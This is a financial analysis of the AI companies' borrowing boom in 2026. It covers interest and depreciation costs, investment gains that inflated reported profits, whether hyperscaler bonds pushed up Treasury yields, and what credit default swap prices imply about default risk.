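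The change of funding may still have alarmed investors because it showed how much cash Alphabet needed. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors instead attributed their disappointment to fears that AI was taking business from Google's search engine, after search revenue grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%. The fall in Alphabet's share price has so many possible causes that it is weak evidence about the effect of debt.

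### What $100 billion of debt earns or costs

Apart from taxes and distress, the effect of borrowing depends on what the company buys with the money. Suppose a profitable company that pays tax at 21% borrows $100 billion at 5.7% to build data centers. It owes $5.7 billion a year in interest. The table shows what shareholders gain or lose each year for different returns on the data centers, measured after depreciation but before interest and tax.

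| Return on the assets | Earned before interest | Change in profit after interest and tax |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $12 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| 8% | $8 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| 5.7% | $5.7 billion | None |
| 4% | $4 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| 0% | Nothing | −$4.5 billion |

If the assets earn 12%, $6.3 billion remains after interest, or $5 billion after tax. If they earn 4%, their earnings fall $1.7 billion short of the interest. The company deducts that shortfall from its other taxable profits, which reduces the loss to shareholders to $1.3 billion. If the company had sold shares to buy the same assets, its total after-tax profit would have risen by $3.2 billion even at the 4% return.

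A company can raise its profits by borrowing and still make its shareholders poorer. Suppose it borrows $100 billion to build data centers that earn 8% a year before tax, or 6.3% after it. Its profit rises by $1.8 billion a year after interest and tax. But if investors want 9% a year after tax from projects this risky, they would value data centers that earned 6.3% forever at about $70 billion. The company would still owe $100 billion, so its shares should lose about $30 billion of their value.

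Earning more than the interest rate is therefore not enough for shareholders, who take more risk than bondholders and want a higher return. Lynam's view that the expected returns exceed the cost of borrowing is a reason to expect higher profits, but not necessarily more valuable shares.

### Interest and depreciation

A year's interest on $309 billion at 5.7% is about $18 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta made about $82 billion of operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, or $327 billion at an annual rate, after Meta's $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. The interest would equal a little over 5% of that annual profit. The true burden is lighter because other companies sold many of the bonds, some of the bonds replaced old debt, and the comparison leaves out the profits of Microsoft and Oracle.

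Interest on its debt has reduced Alphabet's profits only slightly so far. Its interest expense was $1.3 billion in the second quarter, almost five times as much as a year earlier, but only 3% of its operating profit. It earned $1.4 billion in interest on its savings.

The companies' interest costs will grow for as long as they keep borrowing, because most of these bonds won't mature for years. If the hyperscalers sell the $440 billion of bonds that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027, and pay 5.7% on them, their interest costs will rise by another $25 billion a year.

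Depreciation reduces profits more than interest does. If a company borrows $100 billion to buy chips and writes off the cost evenly over five years, depreciation takes $20 billion a year from its profits and interest takes $5.7 billion. To break even, the company has to earn $25.7 billion a year from the chips after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

The useful life of the chips affects profits far more than the interest rate does. If the chips last only three years, depreciation rises by $13.3 billion, to $33.3 billion a year. A one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate would add just $1 billion in expense. Nobody is sure how long the chips will last. According to Chicago Booth, faster models displace AI chips every two or three years, although an older chip can still do useful work.

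The chips could also wear out before the debt is due. If the company sold ten-year bonds to buy chips that last five years, it would still owe the whole $100 billion when the chips wore out. It would then have to buy new ones, possibly by borrowing again, before it had repaid the first bonds.

Much of this depreciation has yet to reduce reported profits. A company starts to depreciate a data center or a chip only when it is ready for use, which can be years after the company began paying for it. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% from a year earlier but less than a sixth of its capex. If the $200 billion it plans to spend in 2026 buys assets that last seven years on average, they will eventually add about $29 billion a year to depreciation, nearly doubling its current annual rate.

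Meta's profits may already show some of the strain. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose by 68% in the third quarter, while its revenue rose by 26%. Without a legal settlement, costs would have risen by 36%, and its operating margin would have fallen from 40% to about 35%. Those costs also include staff and research, so depreciation may not explain the whole decline.

### How much of the profit came from investments

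The Dow Jones article cited strong profits as a reason for shareholders not to worry. The most striking example was Alphabet, whose second-quarter net income was $112.2 billion, up almost 300% from $28.2 billion a year earlier.

About 90% of that increase came from investments in other companies. Alphabet recorded $99 billion of gains on shares it owned, mainly in SpaceX and Anthropic and mostly without selling them. These gains added $77.1 billion to its net income after tax, according to Fortune (2026). Without them, Alphabet would have earned about $35 billion. If the previous year's much smaller gains are also excluded, net income grew roughly 29%, close to the 30% rise in operating profit.

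Amazon's profit got a similar boost. Its second-quarter net income rose from $18.2 billion to $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. If Amazon paid 21% tax on that income, the rest of its profit was about $20 billion.

Such gains can turn into losses just as quickly. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.7 billion in the same period of 2025. Its net income fell by 24% as a result, even though its operating profit rose by 30%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Lango reasonably called the loss "accounting noise", but the same description applies to the much larger gain three months earlier.

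The gains also offer little protection against the debt. They bring in no cash until Alphabet sells the shares, and they depend on the same optimism about AI as the data centers do. If investors lost faith in AI developers, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would lose value while its cloud business lost customers.

Still, operating profits excluding these gains were strong. Google Cloud made $11.1 billion in the third quarter, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, and AWS made $17.8 billion, up from $11.4 billion. So the article's reassurance was sound, though around 30% is a much better description of Alphabet's business growth than 300%.

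### Whether the new spending earns enough

Bank of America Institute compared the hyperscalers' return on invested capital with the cost of that capital. The return is a company's operating profit, normally after tax, divided by the money that shareholders and lenders have put into the business. The cost is the average return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much each group provides. In 2025, the latest year in the comparison, the hyperscalers' returns were still above both this average and the cost of debt alone.

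This is good news about the companies as they stood then, but it shows less about the new spending. The average includes Google's search engine, Microsoft's software and other businesses that make large profits from little equipment. If a company with $500 billion of capital earning 20% invests another $200 billion at only 4%, its average return falls to 15.4%. That is still well above a 9% cost of capital, even though the new investment earns less than half that cost. The data also end before most of the 2026 borrowing.

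Comparing the new spending with the growth in cloud profits gives a rough measure of its return. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's annualized operating profit was about $30 billion higher than a year earlier. Alphabet had spent about $160 billion on capex over the previous four quarters, so each dollar of spending went with about 19 cents of extra yearly profit. For AWS and Amazon, the figure is about 12 cents. Both returns are well above a 5.7% interest rate. After 21% tax, they are also above a 9% cost of capital, though Amazon's only barely.

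This comparison could understate the return on finished AI sites, because some of the spending went into warehouses, satellites and Google's own services, and many of the new data centers were unfinished and had yet to earn anything. It could also overstate the return, because depreciation on those unfinished sites had yet to begin, Google Cloud's profit includes one-time chip sales, and Alphabet records the cost of its shared AI research separately.

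Apollo's Torsten Slok doubts that such profits will last, because the customers depend on investors' money. In August, Slok calculated that companies making chips and other AI equipment had an average profit margin of 41%, while developers of AI models and applications had an operating margin of minus 59%. The developers cover their losses with money from investors and spend much of it on computing power. Slok concluded that the boom's profits are "being funded by investors rather than earned from customers".

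This seems too strong given Slok's own figures. A margin of minus 59% means the developers spend $1.59 for every dollar of revenue. If that holds for the whole group, customers pay for about 63 cents of each dollar the developers spend, and investors pay for the other 37 cents. Some of the spending goes into developing future models, which a company short of money could postpone. Even so, a cloud provider's revenue would fall noticeably if its AI customers had to cut their spending by a third.

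High returns on capital today are compatible with Slok's argument, because a cloud company records the same profit whether its customers pay from sales or from money they have just raised. Some of that money comes from the cloud companies. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Alphabet has committed up to $20 billion more to an unnamed private company if that company meets certain targets by 2030.

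The BIS warned in its June annual report that disappointing returns could bring "a sudden pullback in financing" and turn the investment boom into a long slump. Shareholders would take most of the losses. In Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth, a severe reassessment of AI debt cut the value of AI-linked shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders lost $60 billion to $140 billion. Hepp chose the fall in share prices to illustrate a severe case, not as a forecast. Lenders lose much less because a data center with a financially sound tenant can still cover its debt payments when its owner's shares collapse.

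## How higher bond yields weigh on share prices

Higher bond yields can lower a company's share price even if its expected profits stay the same, because investors can get a better return elsewhere. When a hyperscaler's bonds yield more, some people who would have bought its shares may buy the bonds instead. When Treasury yields rise, investors want a higher return from every share, including those of companies with no debt and no AI business.

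### A company's bonds as an alternative to its shares

In early August, PIMCO's Mohit Mittal said he wanted a return of at least 10% from shares, compared with 7% from bonds. Dow Jones also quoted him as saying that "a lot of things need to go right" for hyperscaler shares to return more than 7% a year over the next decade.

Over ten years, $1,000 grows to $1,967 at 7% a year and to $2,594 at 10%. Mittal would want the extra $627 in return for a shareholder's risk of ending the decade with less than $1,000.

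However, few hyperscaler bonds paid 7%. The average yield in the Dow Jones article was 5.7%, and most of the higher yields came from bonds with very long maturities or from Oracle.

| Bond | Yield |
|---|---|
| Average of hyperscaler bonds due in 2035, August | 5.7% |
| Oracle, due in 2031, July | 6.23% |
| Amazon, due in 2066, when sold in July | 6.25% |
| Alphabet, 30 years, September | 6.4% |
| Alphabet, 20 years, in Australian dollars | 6.98% |
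| Meta, due in 2066, August | About 6.7% to 7.1% |

The yield on Alphabet's 30-year bonds comes from *AI巨头无惧利率发债，挤占国债市场推高长期收益率* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The yield on its Australian-dollar bond comes from BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* and was the highest Alphabet had ever paid on a bond. An American buyer of that bond would lose money if the Australian dollar fell. Patterson and Mallaby put the Meta bond's yield at "well over 7%" in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. But they also gave its spread as 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over the 30-year Treasury, which yielded 5.31% at its August peak. Adding that spread to the Treasury yield gives the lower range in the table.

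Mittal may have been thinking of bonds that finance a single data center. In late September, investment-grade bonds backed by hyperscalers' data center leases had spreads nearly 1.8 points wider than the tenants' own bonds, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026), a Chinese report on research by PIMCO, which bought Meta's Louisiana bonds. Adding that to the 5.7% average gives a yield of about 7.5%. With the same three-point margin, an investor who holds ordinary hyperscaler bonds at 5.7% would want 8.7% from shares.

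The margin is Mittal's preference. No contract sets the return on a share, so analysts can only estimate the equity risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over the yield on safe bonds. PIMCO's June outlook put the American premium near the low end of its range since the Second World War, according to Washinmura's *PIMCO Releases 2026 Secular Economic Outlook* (2026). Most investors were therefore accepting less than usual for the risk of owning shares, while Mittal wanted nearly five percentage points more than the yield on a 30-year Treasury. PIMCO also earns most of its fees from managing bonds, so it gains when clients move money from shares into bonds.

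His doubts about hyperscaler shares are still reasonable. In June, Alphabet's shares cost about $31 for each dollar of annual profit. If the company paid out all its profit, shareholders would get about 3.2% a year, and the rest of their return would have to come from growth. For a total return of 10% a year, profits would have to grow by about 6.8% a year indefinitely. That is far below Alphabet's recent 30% growth, but faster than any large economy grows for long. Alphabet is also spending its cash on data centers instead of paying it out.

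Many investors cannot act on the comparison even if they agree with it. An insurer that needs fixed payments to meet its claims will not buy Alphabet's shares just because they look cheap, and a fund that copies the S&P 500 cannot swap its Alphabet shares for the company's bonds. The pressure on share prices has to come from investors who can choose, such as pension trustees deciding how to divide a fund's money. In its outlook, PIMCO suggested that such investors reconsider the traditional split of 60% in shares and 40% in bonds.

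An investor who switches from Alphabet's shares to its bonds still depends on AI. Apollo's Torsten Slok told Patterson and Mallaby that this weakens the traditional portfolio, in which bonds are supposed to do well when shares do badly. The ten biggest companies now make up 40% of the S&P 500, and AI has driven most of the index's recent returns. A growing part of the corporate bond market also depends on AI. Treasuries offer better protection. Advisor Perspectives' *Old-Fashioned Bond Math for a New-Fashioned Fed* (2026) estimated in July that a ten-year Treasury yielding about 4.55% could return 10% or more in a year if a downturn led central banks to cut interest rates sharply.

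### How a higher required return lowers a share's price

To value a share, investors estimate the cash it will bring them each year and discount each amount for the wait, as they do with a bond's coupons. The simplest version assumes that the cash grows at the same rate forever. Each year's payment is then worth slightly less today than the one before, by a constant ratio, and the endless sum reduces to a short formula:

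price = next year's cash flow / (required return − growth)

The required return has to be higher than the growth rate, or the sum of the discounted future payments would be infinite. Suppose a share will bring in $4 next year and 5% more each year after that, and investors want a 9% return. The price is 4 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $100. If investors want 10% instead, the price falls by a fifth, to 4 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $80.

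The same rise hurts fast-growing companies more, because more of their value lies in distant years:

| Growth | Price at a 9% required return | Price at 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $57 | $50 | −12.5% |
| 5% | $100 | $80 | −20% |
| 7% | $200 | $133 | −33% |

Klement, a strategist at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, warned in late 2025 that rising Treasury yields could increasingly hurt hyperscalers and other growth stocks over the next twelve months. Negative free cash flow makes the hyperscalers even more sensitive to yields, because all the cash that justifies their share prices is still in the future.

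The Treasury part of hyperscalers' bond yields rose by 0.34 percentage points in the year to August. If investors had raised the return they wanted from the $100 share by the same amount, its price would have fallen to $92. For a hyperscaler's own shares, they might raise it by as much as 0.95 points, the full increase in the yield on its bonds, which would lower the price to $81. This loss already includes the effect of investors moving from the company's shares to its bonds, because the price falls until the shares offer a competitive return again.

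The formula overstates the fall in price when investors expect yields to come back down. If they required a 10% return for two years and then 9% again, the $100 share would fall only to about $98.

Expected growth often rises along with yields. If the required return goes from 9% to 10% while expected growth goes from 5% to 5.5%, the price falls by 11% instead of the 20% it would have fallen if growth had stayed at 5%. If growth also rises by one point, the price doesn't fall at all. A strong economy can raise both yields and growth, and so can inflation, since companies charge higher prices and report larger profits. Share prices fall most when yields rise because there are too many bonds for the market to absorb, which doesn't raise profits. Shareholders outside the AI industry therefore have a reason to care whether AI borrowing caused the rise in Treasury yields.

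### The August selloff

In May, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007 (BNN Bloomberg, *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, 2026). It then eased, but climbed to a new high of 5.31% in August.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put part of the blame on AI companies. According to Ma (2026), in *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*, he described much of the year's corporate borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expect such high returns from AI that they hardly care what interest they pay. Bessent suggested that they sell medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones.

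Bessent also expanded the Treasury's buybacks of its own long-term bonds, which Choe and Rugaber (2026) called an unusual intervention. The government can pay for buybacks by selling short-term debt, which leaves investors with fewer long-term bonds. But each buyback was worth only a few billion dollars, in a market of almost $32 trillion. *Bessent Promised to Rescue the Bond Market. It Sold Off Anyway* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 24 August that yields kept climbing even after Bessent defended his approach on television. The investor Stan Druckenmiller, Bessent's former mentor, argued in the Wall Street Journal that the government should deal with its long-term finances instead.

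Economists usually worry about crowding out, in which heavy government borrowing can push up interest rates until private companies give up projects they would otherwise have funded. Bessent was describing the reverse, with companies driving up the government's borrowing costs. The market strategist Ed Yardeni explained this argument in more detail. Issuing so many corporate bonds should normally widen their spreads over Treasuries, Yardeni reasoned, but investors wanted the bonds so much that spreads barely moved. In Yardeni's account, the money came out of Treasuries instead, so Treasury yields had to rise to attract buyers. As evidence, Yardeni pointed out that private foreign investors had bought more American corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year.

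Spreads on the AI companies' own bonds do not fit this account well. They widened by 0.61 percentage points in the year to August, almost twice the rise in the Treasury part of the yield. Advisor Perspectives reported that spreads for companies outside AI had not widened much, and concluded that the market was absorbing the extra bonds "at its source". Yardeni's premise fits corporate bonds as a whole better.

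Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, agreed with Bessent in September, saying that "the competition for capital is real". Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, reported that Warsh blamed the hyperscalers for only part of the rise. Both officials have a reason to blame AI, because the other possible causes include the government's deficit and the Federal Reserve's own policy.

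### Other reasons for yields to rise

The federal government was borrowing almost $2 trillion a year. Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, the war with Iran had raised oil prices, and the economy was growing steadily, all of which made higher interest rates more likely. Investors were also unsure how Warsh would run monetary policy, according to Axios' *What rising Treasury yields are telling us* (2026). In early September, *US bond yields continue to climb* (Rao, 2026) reported that most experts attributed the rise in yields to worries about debt levels and inflation.

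Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) pointed out that yields were also rising in most other G7 countries. American technology companies borrow much less in euros, sterling and yen than in dollars, so they are unlikely to explain the rise abroad.

Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, tested the two main explanations for higher yields, the government deficit and the AI building boom, against data on American saving and investment. A deficit reduces saving, while a building boom raises investment, and either can push up interest rates. Brooks found that the data point "overwhelmingly" to the deficit, and argued that officials in Washington like the AI explanation because it distracts from government borrowing.

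The best argument that AI borrowing contributed to the jump in yields is that the deficit was already huge beforehand, and a constant cause can't explain a sudden change on its own. Huxiu accepted that deficits, oil prices and the Federal Reserve all mattered, but called AI companies the new element, describing them as very large borrowers that hardly respond to interest rates. But higher oil prices and the prospect of rate increases were also new in 2026, and investors can lose patience with a deficit long after it becomes large.

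Mallaby reversed Bessent's complaint, arguing that this was ordinary crowding out, with government borrowing raising the cost of an AI buildout that the administration says it wants. Both views can be true, since Treasuries and Amazon bonds compete for the same buyers, which puts upward pressure on the yields of both.

### How much AI debt adds to the supply of bonds

Hyperscalers have about $520 billion of bonds outstanding, which is less than 2% of the Treasury market. Comparing new supply is fairer, because investors already hold the old bonds but have to find money for the new ones. Maturity also matters, because longer-term bonds carry more interest-rate risk.

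In February, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated the interest-rate risk of new AI bonds in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*. They expected about $300 billion of AI investment-grade bonds in 2026, carrying the same interest-rate risk as up to $360 billion of ten-year bonds. That would be about an eighth of the interest-rate risk that new Treasuries add.

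Bank of America's count had passed their full-year figure by August. If companies kept borrowing at the same monthly pace until December, they would sell at least $460 billion of AI bonds. With a similar mix of maturities, the share would be about a fifth.

De Vere and colleagues also explained why a technology company's bond can weigh more on the market than a bank's. A bank that sells a fixed-rate bond usually uses a swap, a contract that converts its fixed payments into ones that follow short-term rates. The swap passes interest-rate risk from the Treasury market to the buyers of the bank's bond, which leaves less for other investors to absorb. AI companies usually keep their fixed payments, so their bonds don't reduce other investors' risk in this way. When a data center's owner borrows privately at a floating rate, it may use a swap to fix its payments, which adds interest-rate risk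 that bond counts don't include. Market participants thought such swaps might have added the equivalent of $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

Other ratios are higher but harder to interpret. The Japanese bank Nomura estimated that technology giants had borrowed about $200 billion long-term, which Huxiu described as a quarter of the Treasury's annual issuance of notes and bonds. That would put Treasury issuance at only $800 billion, far less than the deficit, so Nomura must have compared AI debt with only part of the government's borrowing.

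In October, a figure attributed to JPMorgan circulated that put hyperscalers' 2026 debt issuance at almost 70% of Treasury bond issuance. *Hyperscaler debt issuance in 2026 is almost 70% of Treasury Bond Issuance* (Mark, 2026) took the figure from a Reddit headline and gave no method. If the figure is genuine, it may compare hyperscaler debt only with the securities the Treasury calls bonds, which run for 20 or 30 years. The government borrows most of its money for shorter periods.

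### Evidence that AI bonds drew buyers away from Treasuries

Slok asked in January who would buy all the new corporate bonds. According to *As U.S. debt soars past $38 trillion, the flood of corporate bonds*, he thought the money might come out of Treasuries, which would push up government yields, or out of mortgage bonds, which would make home loans more expensive.

BNY, a bank that holds securities for large investors, found modest signs of a move out of Treasuries. Its clients' holdings of long-term Treasuries began to fall in mid-June, about when yields started to rise. Banks cut their Treasury holdings by 12% and increased their corporate bond holdings by 9%. Demand at auctions of 20- and 30-year Treasuries also weakened slightly but stayed within its historical range.

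Some of the banks' Treasury selling may be hedging rather than a preference for corporate bonds. A bank that buys an Amazon bond often sells a Treasury of similar maturity to earn the difference in yield without taking more interest-rate risk. These sales still leave more Treasuries for others to buy. Investment managers, meanwhile, increased their Treasury holdings by more than half, though from a smaller base.

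Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the effect on Treasury yields in percentage points. The closest thing is a calculation by PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, which divides the rise in the ten-year yield into two parts. One reflects where investors expect the Federal Reserve to set short-term rates. The other is the term premium, the extra yield investors want for tying up money for ten years instead of repeatedly lending it for short periods. A glut of long bonds should mainly raise the term premium.

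Between 27 February and 27 May, the ten-year yield rose by 0.51 percentage points. Expectations about the Federal Reserve accounted for 0.38 of that, and the term premium for the other 0.13. Even if AI bonds caused the entire increase in the term premium, they would have lowered the price of the $100 share by about 3%. Deficits also push up the term premium, so the true effect was probably smaller. This estimate relies on a statistical model, though, and doesn't cover the summer's rise in yields.

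In September, Karoui returned to the question with more recent data. 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*, a Chinese summary, reports that he identified six bond sales by AI companies over the past year that had surprised investors, judging by unusually sharp falls in the companies' existing bonds around each announcement. He found little evidence that this unexpected borrowing was raising Treasury yields. This is better evidence than a long-term trend, because deficits and inflation barely change on the day of a bond sale. But the method could miss a slow effect from borrowing that investors expected.

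Karoui acknowledged that AI could raise interest rates another way. A building boom increases the demand for savings however companies pay for it, so rates might have risen even if the hyperscalers had used only their own cash. The newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, objected to the idea of a fixed pool of savings, since banks create new money when they lend. In its view, investors' willingness to hold long bonds is what can run short.

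Hyperscalers' bonds may also compete less with Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argued that investors treated the safest hyperscalers' bonds as substitutes for Treasuries when spreads were tiny, but that wider spreads make them less alike. It added that the total amount of AI debt could still raise yields on every kind of bond.

AI borrowing probably pushed Treasury yields up somewhat, but deficits, inflation and expectations about the Federal Reserve probably caused most of the rise. Experts were still debating the matter in mid-November, according to *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026).

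### What yields and shares did after August

Long-term yields rose further after August. *US bond yields spike after Bessent increases buybacks* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that they jumped on 9 September after larger Treasury buybacks failed to impress investors. The ten-year yield reached its own highest level since 2007 on 15 September. By 24 September, the 30-year yield was 5.48% and the ten-year was above 5.2%. In August, PIMCO had still described the ten-year as holding between 3.75% and 4.75%, so it rose by at least 0.45 percentage points within weeks. The Federal Reserve had also started raising interest rates again, which has little to do with a glut of bonds.

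If investors had expected that rise to last and had not changed their growth forecasts, the price of the $100 share would have fallen to about $90. But share prices barely reacted to the August peak. Based on figures in *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007* (Richmond, 2026), the S&P 500 stood at about 7,725 on 19 August. Five days later it stood at about 7,660, 0.8% lower.

The longer record gives even less support for a simple link between yields and share prices. Long-term yields have been rising for several years, yet by August 2026 the S&P 500 had gained about 90% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Much higher profit expectations and a smaller premium for owning shares outweighed the higher yields. Shares might still have risen further if yields had not gone up. The premium is now small, so it has less room to shrink and offset another rise in yields.

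Technology shares fell in the autumn, but bond sales were not the only possible explanation. Alphabet lost more than 11% after its October results showed disappointing search revenue as well as negative free cash flow. The sector fell sharply again in early November, around the time the hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in a week. Those sales may have contributed, but the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had also revived doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, according to 金融界.

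By 10 November, the extra spread on bonds backed by hyperscalers' data center leases had narrowed from nearly 1.8 points to 1.46. PIMCO expected it to narrow further because permit problems and rising costs were delaying construction, which would spread the borrowing over more years. A narrower spread would help bondholders, but the delays could hurt shareholders. At a 9% required return, a project's expected cash is worth about 8% less today if all of it arrives a year late, though postponing some of the spending would offset part of that loss.

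## Whether the price of default insurance warns of falling shares

Manish Kabra of Société Générale advised shareholders worried about AI debt to "Watch CDS, Not EPS, for Hyperscalers", meaning the price of insuring bonds through credit default swaps (CDS) rather than earnings per share. CDS prices have risen a lot since then, most of all for Oracle, but they are useful as a warning only if they move before share prices do.

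### How a credit default swap works

The buyer of a CDS pays the seller a fixed percentage of the insured amount each year, usually for five years. If the company defaults, the payments stop and the seller pays the difference between the bonds' face value and their market value after the default. On 19 August 2026, insurance on Oracle's debt cost 2.13% a year, up from 0.43% a year earlier, according to Dow Jones. Insuring $10 million of bonds therefore cost $213,000 a year. If Oracle had defaulted and its bonds had fallen to 40 cents on the dollar, the buyer would have received $6 million.

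The buyer doesn't need to own any Oracle bonds, and can make money without a default. By 4 December the price had reached a record 3.85%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. A new buyer then had to pay $172,000 a year more than the August buyer for the same protection. The August buyer could have sold the contract, which had nearly five years left, for roughly $630,000. That is the total value of the yearly saving, after discounting and allowing for the chance that a default would end the payments early.

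When a default looks likely, sellers of default insurance want much of the payment up front. *2008年再现？* (赵, 2026), a Chinese report on the CDS market, reports that insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt in October cost $1.82 million up front and another $125,000 every quarter. The first year of insurance therefore cost about 23% of the insured amount.

CDS prices usually stay close to the spreads on the same company's bonds, because an investor who owns a bond and insures it removes most of the default risk and so should earn about what a Treasury pays. On 20 July, the spread on an Oracle bond due in 2036 widened to about 2.05 percentage points, and the five-year CDS reached 2.03%, a record at the time, according to iFeng.

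### From the price to the odds of default

Suppose sellers of insurance only wanted to break even. Each year they would collect the price, and they would expect to lose the chance of default multiplied by the part of the debt that bondholders fail to recover. Setting the two equal gives a rule of thumb:

yearly probability of default ≈ price / (1 − recovery rate)

Traders usually assume that bondholders recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, and so lose 60%. The August price of default insurance on Oracle's debt, 2.13% a year, then implies a default probability of 2.13% / 0.6, or about 3.6% a year. Over five years, that compounds to about a 17% chance of default.

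The table applies the same rule to other prices. The October figures come from 赵, Oracle's December price from BriefTea, and the rest from Dow Jones.

| Company and date | Yearly price | Implied default risk, one year | Implied default risk, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, August 2025 | 0.33% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | 0.56% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | 1.01% | 1.7% | 8% |
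| Meta, October 2026 | 1.08% | 1.8% | 9% |
| SpaceX, October 2026 | 2.26% | 3.8% | 17% |
| Oracle, August 2025 | 0.43% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Oracle, August 2026 | 2.13% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Oracle, 4 December 2026 | 3.85% | 6.4% | 28% |

The implied risk of default depends on the recovery rate, which is a guess. The August price would imply a 13% risk of default within five years if Oracle's bondholders recovered 20% of what they were owed, and a 24% risk if they recovered 60%.

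The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default climbed through the autumn. It reached 2.88% on 14 October, when prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also hit records, though at much lower levels, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. It was 3.56% on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026).

### Why the true odds are probably lower

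Investment-grade companies hardly ever default. Dow Jones put total defaults at less than 1% of the market over 26 years. In S&P's long-run records, fewer than 2% of companies rated BBB have defaulted within five years, compared with roughly 17% of companies rated B, which is well into junk. The December price of default insurance implies a 28% chance of default for Oracle, which S&P still rates BBB-. Investors may well think Oracle is weaker than its rating suggests, but the price probably also includes much more than the expected loss from default.

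Part of the price of default insurance is a reward for taking risk. Sellers charge more than they expect to pay out because defaults tend to come together in bad times, when the sellers' other investments are losing money too. Giesecke, Longstaff, Schaefer and Strebulaev (2011), in *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, studied American corporate bonds from 1866 to 2008 and found that spreads were about twice as large as the losses from default. Halving Oracle's December price would lower its five-year risk of default to about 15%, and halving Alphabet's August price would lower its risk to a little over 2%. This correction is crude, since the reward varies a lot between companies and over time.

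Some buyers also need the insurance whatever it costs. A bank that has lent Oracle billions may have to reduce its exposure before it can lend more. Morgan Stanley expects such hedging to increase, Zhao reported. Other investors buy Oracle CDS as protection against trouble anywhere in AI, because it is one of the easiest AI contracts to trade. Their buying raises the price of Oracle CDS even if they are worried about another company.

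Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* disputes one version of this explanation, in which banks that deal in new bonds push up CDS prices by insuring the bonds they hold. Even if Apollo is right about the dealers, banks protecting their loans and investors protecting their AI shares could still be raising the price.

A buyer may also be betting on a downgrade. A cut to junk would not trigger a payout, but it would raise the price of the insurance, so the buyer could sell it at a profit. In July, Morgan Stanley's Lindsay Tyler wrote that a cut to junk was not imminent for Oracle but remained a longer-term risk, according to iFeng.

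Thin trading was a stronger reason to treat the price with caution in 2025 than it is now. Traders then exchanged only $50 million to $100 million of insurance a week on a typical AI company, so a few large orders could move the price. By October 2026 they were trading hundreds of millions of dollars a day. Morgan Stanley counted more than $9 billion a week in September across seven companies, including Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia, up from less than $2 billion in July. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* attributed the surge to investors seeking protection against a reversal in AI. More trading makes the price a more reliable measure of what buyers will pay, but they may be paying for something other than the risk of default.

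### Kabra's correlation

Kabra compared changes in the hyperscalers' CDS prices with changes in their forward price-earnings ratios, which are the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions and in exact proportion. Over about five years the correlation was −0.29, meaning that valuations had a weak tendency to fall when insurance became more expensive. From October 2025, when Oracle's CDS price first jumped, the correlation was −0.49.

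Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with CDS prices accounts for only 8% of the variation in valuations over the five years and 24% in the later period.

The later period covers only about ten months, and Dow Jones does not say whether Kabra used daily, weekly or monthly changes. With about 45 weekly changes, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.23 to −0.69, so the true correlation might not have strengthened at all. With daily changes, it would run from about −0.38 to −0.59, which would make a real strengthening more likely.

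Kabra chose to start the period at Oracle's jump because it was dramatic, which makes the result harder to interpret. A few weeks of large moves can dominate a correlation over a short period. Oracle may also dominate the average. Its CDS price rose by 1.70 percentage points in the year to August, while Alphabet's rose by 0.23. If the other three hyperscalers' prices rose as much as Alphabet's, Oracle accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in a simple average of the five.

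The five-year figure has a different weakness. Most of the largest companies had no CDS trading until late 2025, according to the research firm Bespoke, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026). Dow Jones gave an Alphabet price for August 2025, but it may have been a dealer's quote that nobody traded on. Stale quotes would weaken the measured correlation, so some of the apparent strengthening may only mean that prices began to come from actual trades.

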